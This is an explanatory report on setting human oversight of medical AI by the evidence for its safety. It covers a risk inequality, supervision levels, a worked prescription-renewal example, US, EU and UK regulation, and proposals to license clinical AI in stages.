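# Setting the required human oversight of medical AI by the evidence for its safety

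## What does it mean to set human oversight by evidence?

Medical AI tools are computer programs that do part of a clinician's work, such as reading a scan, proposing a treatment or renewing a prescription. Human oversight means that doctors, nurses or pharmacists check what a tool does and can stop or correct it. Under evidence-graded oversight, how much checking a tool must have depends on how strong the evidence is that it acts safely and effectively. At first, a clinician approves everything a new tool does. The checking becomes lighter if the tool's record is good, and closer again if the record worsens.

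Several groups proposed versions of this in 2026. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) argues that a clinical system should be given autonomy only on the basis of accumulated evidence and the results of human review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends much the same for all AI agents, meaning programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Neither document gives a number for how much evidence each level of autonomy should require, which is a harder question.

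### Tools that inform and tools that act

An assistive tool informs a clinician, who makes the decision. An autonomous tool's output takes effect without a clinician first approving it. *Valuing diagnostic AI*, a paper on how health systems should pay for such software, describes one of each. The assistive program measures the plaque in a patient's arteries from a heart scan, and the doctor still makes the diagnosis. The autonomous program, which the US Food and Drug Administration has approved, diagnoses diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without a clinician's immediate input.

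Assistive and autonomous tools differ in where their output goes. The same model could draft a prescription renewal for a doctor to sign or send it straight to the pharmacy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes this point about agents in general, noting that developers can choose how much autonomy to give a system separately from what it is capable of. A regulator can therefore limit a very capable tool to an assistive role while evidence about it comes in.

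The word "autonomous" has no fixed meaning in medicine. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which guides the wording of US billing codes, recognises three levels of autonomous software. Level I software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a physician must accept or reject. Level II software goes ahead unless someone cancels within a reasonable time. Level III software starts treatment itself and continues until a physician steps in. If "autonomous" means acting without a clinician's prior approval in each case, Level I software is assistive rather than autonomous.

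### Four degrees of supervision

Supervision of a tool can take four main forms, here from the closest to the lightest.

| Form | Which decisions a clinician checks | When | What the check can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review | All of them | Before the decision reaches the patient or pharmacy | Prevent the error |
| Retrospective review | All of them | After the decision has taken effect | Correct the error, if there is time |
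| Sampled audit | A share, usually drawn at random | After the decision has taken effect | Correct the sampled cases and expose errors that recur |
| Escalation only | Those that reach a clinician by escalation | Whenever that happens | Settle cases that somebody, or the tool, has flagged |

Escalation means that the tool, the patient or another professional, such as a pharmacist, hands a case to a clinician. It should be available at every level of oversight, and at the lightest level it is the only form of oversight. That level roughly matches the top level of autonomy in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), where an agent runs a whole clinical workflow and calls a human when there is an exception.

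Relying on software to alert doctors when they are needed places a heavy demand on it. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that adjusts drug doses. While doctors watch continually, they can catch a bad dose even if the system detects no problem. Once they stop watching, the system has to detect when its output may be wrong and alert them, which it won't do for errors it makes with high confidence.

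### The rule

Required supervision falls as evidence of safe unsupervised performance grows, and it rises with the severity and irreversibility of a wrong decision. A simple inequality shows how the two halves trade against each other. A regulator may allow lighter supervision when

u × h ≤ t

Here u is the highest rate of serious errors that is plausible given the tool's record, h is the harm that one such error would do under the lighter supervision, and t is the average harm per case that the regulator will accept. One candidate for t is the average harm per case in ordinary care, since Festor and colleagues judge safety against care without AI.

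The quantity u reflects the evidence about a tool rather than its true error rate, which nobody knows. A new tool may be excellent, but without a record its u is high and it stays under close review. Two equally safe tools can face different supervision because clinicians have watched one for longer. If a wrong decision would do ten times the harm, the record has to bring u down to a tenth as high before the same supervision becomes acceptable. Nobody can put an exact figure on h, so in practice regulators would use categories and judgement, but the same trade-off would apply.

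Irreversibility also determines which forms of supervision are useful. A doctor who discovers the next morning that daily tablets were renewed by mistake can ring the patient, who may have taken one, but if the mistake was an injection, the doctor can only treat the consequences. For some actions, then, retrospective review can at best protect later patients.

The evidence must also be about the job the tool will do. A high score on a medical licensing examination is weak evidence that a program can safely act on a patient's record. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging medical language models (programs trained to read and write text) by whether the evidence is sufficient for a defined purpose at a particular level of autonomy. The evidence must also include the tool's own decisions before any clinician corrected them. Otherwise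 it shows only how the tool and clinician perform together, which is not enough to decide whether the clinician's review can be removed.

### Two simpler rules

A regulator could instead set a fixed level of supervision for each risk class. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* sorts tools into four tiers by how severe and direct the harm from an error would be, from administrative software up to systems that intervene directly or under time pressure. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a review of AI in medical research, bases the strictness of governance on both risk and the tool's autonomy.

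Sorting by risk lets a regulator set supervision before a tool has treated anyone, and a company cannot get lighter supervision by presenting a flattering record. But two tools in the same class get the same supervision even if one has made no serious error in 50,000 cases and the other has never been used outside the laboratory. The maker therefore has little reason to collect evidence, and supervision does not tighten when a tool gets worse. Evidence-graded oversight still uses the risk class to set h in the inequality, but also takes the tool's record into account.

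The other simple rule requires a clinician for every decision. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) defended this rule when it objected to the state's programme for automated prescription renewals. The board argued that each refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, in which a practitioner adjusts the dose, checks for side effects and new drug interactions, and confirms that the medicine still works. Without one, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians also wants AI confined to a supporting role. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, cites this position and rejects it.

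The board is right that renewals need assessment, but it does not follow that only a person can carry one out. The board disagrees on this point with supporters of graded oversight, who think a tool's record can show whether it is able to do the assessment. What the tool would replace is also disputed. Doctronic, the company in the Utah programme, wrote in the proposal attached to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. If so, the fair comparison is between the tool and a clinician who signs the renewal hurriedly, without that contact.

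*Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* raises a different objection, that a blanket demand for a human in the loop is too vague. It proposes letting software flag a missing follow-up appointment by itself, provided the action is logged and a clinician can override it, while clinicians keep control over starting or adjusting a medicine. Human review may also be superficial. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, approval fatigue, in which people faced with a stream of confirmation requests begin to approve them without scrutiny.

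Still, the rule has one strength that graded oversight lacks. It works without anyone having to get the statistics right.

### What a scheme has to contain

Suppose a network of clinics wants to use a tool that renews prescriptions for blood pressure tablets. The tool, patient and numbers in this example are made up, but the checks resemble those in real proposals.

The network first needs a defined task, which for this tool is renewing an adult's existing prescription at the same dose for 90 days. For a product that the law treats as a medical device, the closest legal idea is intended use. This is the purpose, users and setting that the maker states, and a regulator judges the product against it. Some limits are hard stops, fixed conditions under which the tool may not proceed, such as pregnancy or the lack of a kidney test in the past year. The limits matter because evidence about one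 task is of little use in judging another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue certificates capping a system's autonomy for one technical specification and one setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed.

The next step is to choose a starting level of oversight. This tool has no safety record, and a wrong renewal can put someone in hospital, so it starts under pre-release review. A tool that only sends appointment reminders could reasonably start with less oversight.

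A gate is the measured standard that a tool must meet before its supervision is reduced. The network writes its gate down before the first case. Reviewing clinicians must accept at least 98% of the tool's decisions (the agreement rate, or concordance), and none of the rejected decisions may be dangerous. The second condition is needed because a tool with 98% agreement could still make two dangerous decisions in every hundred. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on laboratories that run experiments automatically, insists that supervision be reduced on demonstrated competence rather than on a timetable. Six months without problems would therefore not be enough if the tool had handled few patients.

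Reporting and audits provide ongoing evidence about the tool's safety. Each month the tool's maker reports to the network how many renewals the tool approved, refused and escalated, how often clinicians overruled it, and any complaint or injury. Auditors who do not work for the maker then examine a sample of the cases, because monthly totals can leave out a great deal. Reporting and audits have to continue after supervision becomes lighter, because clinicians then produce less evidence by checking fewer cases.

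The last part is reversion, the return to closer supervision after an incident, a failed audit or a change to the tool. In *Safe-SDL* the return is automatic, and progress resumes only after someone has found the cause and verified the repair. Reversion must also address drift, a change in performance over time as patients, medical practice or the software changes. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, warn of silent failure, in which a system appears to run normally while its clinical usefulness declines. No single event marks the start of this decline, so a scheme that waits for an incident will respond late.

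### One renewal at four levels

A 58-year-old man asks the tool to renew his lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. Another doctor has recently prescribed him spironolactone, and the two drugs together can raise the potassium in his blood to a dangerous level. When the tool asks what else he takes, he says "a water pill". Spironolactone is a water pill, but many patients take lisinopril with a different, safer one. The tool records the safer one and approves the renewal.

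Under pre-release review, a doctor opens the renewal request before the pharmacy receives it. She reads the conversation, notices that it doesn't name the patient's water pill, and calls him. She then rejects the renewal, orders a blood test and logs a dangerous disagreement, which keeps the AI under pre-release review. The network receives 200 requests a day, and at three minutes each, reviewing them takes clinicians ten hours.

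Under retrospective review, the pharmacy fills the prescription at once and the doctor reads the same file the next morning. If she finds a mistake, she calls the pharmacy and the patient, who has probably taken one tablet by then. Patients wait less, but clinicians save no time because the doctor still reads 200 files.

With a sampled audit of 5%, she reads ten files in half an hour. This man's file has a one in twenty chance of being among them, so he has lost most of his protection. The audit is far better at finding a mistake that the tool keeps making. If 40 patients in a month give the same answer and the tool mishandles it each time, the chance that the sample includes at least one of their files is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Her job also changes from deciding about a patient to looking for patterns across patients. When she finds the repeated mistake, the network returns the tool to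 pre-release review until the maker has corrected the tool and it has passed the gate again.

Under escalation only, she doesn't see the file unless someone sends it to her. The tool registered no uncertainty, so it doesn't escalate the case. A pharmacist may notice both drugs on the screen and call, or the man may ask to speak to a doctor. If neither happens, he takes the tablets.

### Why the question has become pressing

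When medical AI only gave advice, a clinician made each decision, so how much to supervise the AI hardly arose as a separate question. Tools now act on patients. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, a news release from January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce described its programme as the first in the country with state approval to let an AI system take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

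Such tools are attractive because they save time and widen access, but checking every case takes away much of both benefits. Zabolotnii and colleagues note that even when AI writes good clinical text, physicians must spend considerable time verifying it, because they remain accountable for it. In the invented network, the ten hours of daily review limit how many patients the tool can serve, however fast it runs. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. The company has a commercial interest in that argument, but a place with too few doctors to renew prescriptions will also have too few to check a machine's renewals one by one.

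## What do existing rules require, and do they depend on evidence?

A clinic in one of those counties could not decide on its own to let a tool work unchecked. Device law governs what a company may sell, and other laws reserve certain decisions for clinicians. None of the rules below automatically lowers the required supervision as a tool's record improves. Some let the maker submit evidence to a regulator and ask that the tool be allowed to work with less supervision, while others require a clinician however good the evidence is.

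| Rules | Can better evidence lower the supervision required? | By what route |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Yes | The maker applies to sell the tool for a more autonomous use |
| US exemption for decision-support software | No | The exemption ends when the clinician stops deciding |
| US state laws that reserve decisions for clinicians | No | The state has to change or waive the law |
| EU device rules and AI Act | Partly | The maker justifies lighter oversight to an outside assessor, but someone must still be able to intervene |
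| UK device and medicines rules | For devices yes, for prescribing no | The maker supports a wider claim for the device; only new legislation can change who prescribes |

### Autonomy as a claim the maker must support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device by its intended use, so the same software can need very different evidence depending on what its maker says it is for. Suppose a company sells a program that reads photographs of the retina. If the company says the program marks suspicious areas for an eye doctor, it has to show that doctors do well with the program's help. If it says the program decides who needs an eye doctor, it has to show that the program does well alone, because nobody will be there to correct its mistakes.

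A maker can submit its evidence to FDA by three main routes. Under 510(k), it shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification, which creates a category that later devices can join. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. A company that wants to make an assistive tool autonomous has to apply again, because this is a major change to the tool's intended use. Data from thousands of supervised cases may strengthen the application, but the required supervision stays the same until FDA agrees to change it.

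*FDA Clears AI-Based Device to Detect Diabetes-Related Eye Problems*, from the trade magazine CLP, describes IDx-DR, the program for diabetic eye disease, as the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. Its maker applied in January 2018, and FDA announced its decision on 11 April. FDA's summary limits the program to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy (damage to the retina), and to one model of camera. The maker supported its application with a clinical trial of the program working alone, and FDA authorised autonomous use without first requiring a period in which eye doctors checked every result.

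The program's narrow range of outputs also limits the harm it can do. According to *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), a news item from the American College of Physicians, the program can only recommend seeing an eye care professional or being screened again in 12 months. A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, who will probably discover the mistake. A missed case is more dangerous because it can leave the disease untreated for a year.

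FDA wrote the new category into its regulations with *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022). The order sets special controls, which are requirements for every device of the type. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists later clearances in the category for AEYE Health, Digital Diagnostics and Eyenuk. Developers in the United States have therefore been able to use evidence to remove a clinician's review since 2018, though only for one task and one product at a time.

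A clinician can also make the important decisions in advance. UpDoc, an app that FDA cleared in December 2025, tells people with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take without a clinician approving each instruction. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* says that a clinician first chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. A language model then talks with the patient while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, according to *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe.

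FDA accepted UpDoc as equivalent to an earlier insulin system without relying on a clinical study. The evidence consisted of software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app without dangerous mistakes. That seems reasonable for the dose calculation, since the same inputs always produce the same dose. It is less clearly enough for the conversation, because patients can report their blood sugar by voice, and if the app misheard a reading, it would apply a correct formula to the wrong number.

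### What FDA stopped reviewing in January 2026

Some software needs no FDA review because a clinician stands between it and the patient. In 2016 Congress took certain decision-support programs out of the legal definition of a device. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
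- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA widened its reading of these conditions on 6 January 2026 and reissued the document on 29 January as *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares it with the 2022 version. Under the 2022 version, a program that gave one specific recommendation, or a risk score for a disease, was a device. FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules for such programs where only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions, so their makers no longer need premarket review. Its examples include a program that recommends a particular antibiotic and one that predicts a patient's risk of future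 heart trouble.

Programs are still devices and still need review if they predict a heart attack within the next 24 hours, read scans, or give their recommendations directly to patients.

Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers in the field, largely welcome the clearer text. But they note that FDA did not ask for public comment, and they wonder whether it put innovation ahead of patient safety. The National Law Review points out that FDA does not explain how it will decide that only one option is appropriate.

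Unlike evidence-graded oversight, the exemption doesn't require a maker to prove to FDA that its program is accurate, because a clinician is supposed to catch the errors. The maker generally doesn't have to prove that clinicians catch them, either. FDA recommends that makers describe their validation studies to users, and says some may need to test whether clinicians can follow the program's reasoning. It also recognises automation bias, and refuses the exemption to software for urgent decisions because people rely more on software when they are under time pressure. But a doctor approving 200 routine renewals a day may have little more time to think about each one than a doctor making an urgent decision.

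The blood pressure tool in the invented network might qualify for the exemption while a doctor decides on each renewal. Once it sends renewals to the pharmacy itself, it no longer just gives recommendations to a professional, and its maker would need FDA's agreement to the autonomous use. A program can therefore go from no premarket review to a full application in one step. A good record helps with the application, but it cannot extend the exemption to a tool that acts alone.

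### What FDA has said about generative and agentic tools

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a grid with two scales. The first covers what the tool does, which may be giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a professional's supervision, or acting with full autonomy. The second covers the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would rank as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

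FDA would judge a tool by what it does in practice. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, reports that adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive answer would not make it count as mere information. FDA would also count excessive caution as a failure, because sending every patient to the emergency department does harm.

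The grid resembles the inequality in the first section, and its consequences scale corresponds to h. The amount of evidence needed could rise with a tool's position on the grid, but FDA gives no thresholds. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that FDA has not said how closely it would scrutinize tools in each part of the grid, or how the grid fits with the three existing device risk classes.

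FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring might include repeating the original tests, watching for drift and having clinicians review a sample of real cases. Innolitics strongly favours this approach. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model, frozen months before launch, while monitoring can find failures nobody predicted. The firm sells this kind of work, but its point about frozen versions is good.

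If FDA allowed autonomous use early and relied on monitoring, its approach would still differ from a rule that starts every tool under full human review. The first patients would be exposed to errors that monitoring found only later. That risk is easier to accept when a mistake can still be corrected.

FDA might also not go through with it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that FDA has previously offered to let later data fill gaps in premarket evidence but has been reluctant to do so in practice. Lenz adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that introduces the paper, expressly does not address that question.

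FDA proposes no separate rules for AI agents and asks whether they need extra oversight. Among other abilities, it might test whether an agent stops for a human before taking an irreversible action. That would keep a clinician involved where correcting the action later would help least.

FDA's paper is neither law nor draft guidance. It had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, published its report *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales with some refinements. Covington notes that FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came only years later. In the meantime, a maker that wants autonomy for its device has to use the existing routes.

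### A federal attempt to get a heart-failure agent authorised

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal research funder, is paying companies to try this. In January 2026, its *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) invited proposals for an agent that deals directly with heart patients. BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI in high-risk clinical care* (2026) says the agent's tasks would include judging whether a patient is in heart failure and increasing a medicine, as a cardiologist might do over the phone. The heart-failure proposal described earlier would have kept clinicians in control of that step.

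Haider Warraich, who manages the programme, linked the choice of heart failure to FDA's need for a specific intended use. An agent for "heart care" would be very hard to test, because no trial could cover everything it might do. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* gives a three-year timeline to authorisation. ARPA-H has since chosen its teams. It justifies the programme partly by the need for better access to care, since nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist.

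ARPA-H is also funding a second AI, an "overseer" that would monitor clinical agents after hospitals start using them. In its discussion paper, FDA also asks whether supervisory software could do part of the monitoring. An overseer could read every case without tiring, which no clinician can. But it would need its own evidence that it works, and it might make the same mistakes as the agent. For example, if both programs take "a water pill" to mean the safer drug, the overseer won't flag the error.

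### State laws that require a clinician regardless

FDA's permission allows a company to sell a device, but the states decide who may practise medicine. Several have recently reserved particular decisions for people:

- California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a physician or another qualified professional deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. The law binds health insurers.
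- Arizona passed a similar law in 2025, under which an insurer's medical director must personally review such a denial.
- Illinois banned AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy in August 2025. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates.
- Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates, under Senate Bill 1188 of 2025.

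These laws have no provision for loosening their restrictions when evidence shows that an AI is safe. If a trial showed that an AI therapist helped patients more than human therapists do, the Illinois ban would still apply. The California law is easier to defend on the logic of graded oversight, because it restricts only decisions against the patient. An insurer may still let software approve care, since a mistaken approval usually costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal can leave the patient without treatment.

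Federal law allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to prescribe it. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025, would let an AI count as such a practitioner if FDA had authorised it and the state allowed it. Permission to prescribe would then depend partly on the evidence FDA reviewed. Without such a change, a company needs the state to amend its law or, as Utah did for prescription renewals, waive it for a trial.

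### The European Union

The EU regulates medical AI under two sets of rules. One, the Medical Device Regulation, requires a maker to have clinical evidence for its product's claimed purpose. Makers of most decision software must also satisfy a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale. The regulation classifies such software largely by how much harm wrong information could do to the patient. It has no general rule that a clinician must check each output.

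The AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in all sectors, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI devices that need a notified body's assessment. Article 14 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

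Article 14 does not require a person to approve every medical decision. It does require human confirmation for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For a medical tool with modest risks, reviewing decisions afterwards, or even auditing only a sample of them, could satisfy the article, provided that someone competent can still step in.

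Article 26 requires the hospital or clinic to follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may be dangerous. If the instructions require a doctor to confirm each result, a hospital could not drop that check just because its last 10,000 cases went well. It would have to persuade the maker to change the instructions, and the maker might then need a new assessment.

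In the EU, better evidence can reduce the human oversight a tool requires, but only indirectly, because Article 14 of the AI Act does not mention a tool's track record. The maker has to argue that its evidence shows the risk is low, and the notified body has to accept the argument. Some oversight is required however strong the evidence is.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI were in force by late July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. AI in regulated products, including medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028, and systems on a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients, from 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by its date is generally exempt until its maker changes the design significantly,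 so some tools could avoid Article 14 for much longer.

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move medical devices, along with other regulated products, to a part of the Act where most of its duties do not apply directly, as IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* reports. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that medical devices nevertheless remain in the high-risk category and have to meet both the Act and the medical device rules. The Commission's health department has separately proposed taking AI devices out of the high-risk category unless the Commission later puts them back, according to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*. If lawmakers adopt this proposal before August 2028, Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to most medical devices.

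### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces British device law, which is still based on the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Those regulations grew out of older EU rules. As in the United States, a maker must state what its device is for and support that claim, and no general rule requires a clinician to check each output. Better evidence can therefore support more autonomous use. The weakness is that makers may certify some software themselves as low-risk, so an outside body doesn't always test their claims.

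The rules on prescribing are stricter. Under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, a pharmacy normally needs a prescription from a doctor or another authorised professional before it supplies a prescription-only medicine. The list of authorised prescribers does not include software, and adding it would require new legislation, however strong the evidence for the device.

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on new rules. That winter the commission called for evidence on how to modernise the rules, keep patients safe as AI changes, and divide responsibility between companies, health services and clinicians. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that the work was still going on in October 2026, when British and American officials discussed it at a conference in Boston. For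 now, a British maker can seek a more autonomous use for its device, but the law sets out no stages through which the device could qualify for that use.

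## Could medical AI be licensed in stages, as clinicians are?

Doctors and nurses gain independence in stages. A new doctor treats patients under close supervision, and senior colleagues supervise less as the trainee proves able to do the work. Since 2022, several groups have proposed regulating medical AI in much the same way, and most want examinations, a supervised period and a licence that a regulator can withdraw.

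### How clinicians earn independence

To practise independently in the United States, a doctor must normally earn a medical degree, pass the three-part US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and complete a period of supervised clinical work called residency. *Position* (2026), a paper on the training of medical AI, notes that residency typically lasts as long as medical school and residents learn by seeing what happens to the patients they treat.

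Senior doctors supervise residents less closely as training progresses. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits American residencies, distinguishes three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, a senior doctor watches the key parts of the work. Under indirect supervision, the senior doctor isn't watching but is immediately available to help. At the lightest level, the senior doctor reviews the case afterwards.

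Many training programmes now make this decision one task at a time. They divide a specialty into "entrustable professional activities", such as admitting a patient from the emergency department, and supervisors watch a trainee do each one and judge whether they can do it alone. A resident may therefore put in a drip unaided but still need a senior doctor in the room to drain fluid from a patient's chest. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* recommends the same method for radiologists learning to work with AI. Assessors would observe whether a trainee recognises a wrong suggestion from the software, overrides it and records why, which a multiple-choice test can't show.

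Even a fully trained doctor's authority has limits. Each hospital decides which procedures the doctor may perform there, reviews the results, and can suspend that permission. State medical boards investigate complaints and can revoke the doctor's licence.

Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate training in diagnosis and prescribing, reach independence by another route. *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022) sorts the state laws into three groups. In "full practice" states such as Massachusetts, nurse practitioners can work without a physician's oversight. In "reduced practice" states such as Arkansas, they need a written agreement with a physician, who works with them on nearly equal terms. In "restricted practice" states such as Florida, a physician supervises them and delegates authority to them. The agreement in reduced practice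 states lists what the nurse may do and prescribe, and how the physician will check the work. States can forbid agreements from covering some things, as Arkansas did with controlled drugs.

Many states have loosened these laws as evidence accumulated. A systematic review that Morrell and colleagues cite found that full practice improved access to care, particularly in rural areas, without lowering its quality. This evidence was about the profession as a whole, and a state's nurse practitioners gain independence together when the legislature changes the law, whereas residents earn trust individually.

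### A practice agreement for software

Morrell and colleagues want the FDA to assign each autonomous tool to one of three models based on these laws. Under the supervisory model, a physician reviews every decision before it takes effect. Under the collaborative model, a physician decides how much to check and writes this into a protocol. Under the independent model, no physician oversees the tool.

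One example is a program that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. A physician would check every prescription under the supervisory model, but under the collaborative model might check every tenth one and all those for children. The physician could also switch off some of a tool's functions, or let it treat ordinary high blood pressure by itself while staying closely involved with patients who had recently had a heart attack. A collaborating physician would have to work at the practice, specialise in the relevant field and be trained to oversee the tool. A regulator such as the state medical board could revoke the protocol after complaints.

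The main reason to involve a physician is that other ways of monitoring a tool produce poor evidence. The FDA has estimated that only 0.5% of medical device incidents are reported, and patients who use an autonomous tool often can't tell whether its advice was good.

Under the framework, oversight should decrease as the quality of the evidence rises. The framework gives the most weight to tests that resemble practice, in which physicians and the tool assess the same patients independently. But it suggests a minimum level of oversight for each level of risk. A tool for non-serious conditions could run independently, and one for serious conditions would need at least a collaborative protocol. A tool for critical conditions would always need pre-release review, with a physician approving each decision, however good its record. This differs from the inequality in the first section, where a low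 enough error rate can offset a very high harm. The article doesn't specify how FDA should weigh risk against evidence, so a maker could not tell in advance how much evidence would move its tool from one oversight model to the next.

### Proposals to license the software itself

A practice agreement makes a physician responsible for the tool, whereas a licence would treat the software itself as a practitioner. Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra proposed such a licence in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2025). They think generative AI fits the device rules badly, for three reasons that Dattani lays out in *From Software to Practitioner* (2025). The rules assume a fixed product that a regulator can review once, but developers keep updating these models. They assume a narrow use, but one model might read scans, dose medicines and counsel patients. They also assume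 a single manufacturer, but one company may build the base model and others adapt or extend it.

Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health policy institute where Bressman is a fellow, describes the plan alongside its equivalents for clinicians. A developer would apply to license the base model, which would have to pass an AI equivalent of national board examinations in each intended competence. The model would then complete a supervised "residency" in accredited health systems. The licence would specify which functions the model may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy, and would come with guidance on how closely a clinician should supervise each function. Reading a scan and choosing a treatment could have different levels of supervision under one licence.

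Hospitals would decide which of the model's licensed functions to use, as they do with their doctors, and could switch the model off if local results fell below a threshold. Every year the model would retake updated tests, and its clinical results would go to a digital board, which would also handle complaints. The board could put a model on probation, order a software patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it would keep a public database of disciplined models. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for restricted or higher-risk functions, and the developer for those the model performs more independently.

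Ideally, the board would be a new federal body. The FDA could still assess models before release, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle discipline.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a second licensing plan, for autonomous tools, in JAMA in April 2026. They want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by developers' fees. Its certification would bind the states, but they would keep control of matters such as scope of practice and enforcement.

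In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman explained how this would work for a model providing primary care in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. The model would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the USMLE and on any relevant specialty examination. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, with clinicians reviewing its cases, until it had handled a set number of patients adequately. It would receive a licence only after this period, for a defined scope in that setting. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last one or two years, and renewal would depend on continued monitoring.

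Bergman argues that only autonomous tools can make up for the shortage of doctors, because tools that help doctors work faster are still limited by how many doctors there are. During the supervised period, though, the rural clinic would have to find reviewers elsewhere. They could work remotely, but they would know less about the patients and the area.

The examination would probably exclude few models. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) notes that an early version of ChatGPT had achieved a passing score on the licensing examination by 2023. The median is higher than the passing score, but models have improved a great deal since then. Most of the useful evidence would have to come from the supervised period, and Bergman does not specify how many patients it should include or what error rate would be acceptable.

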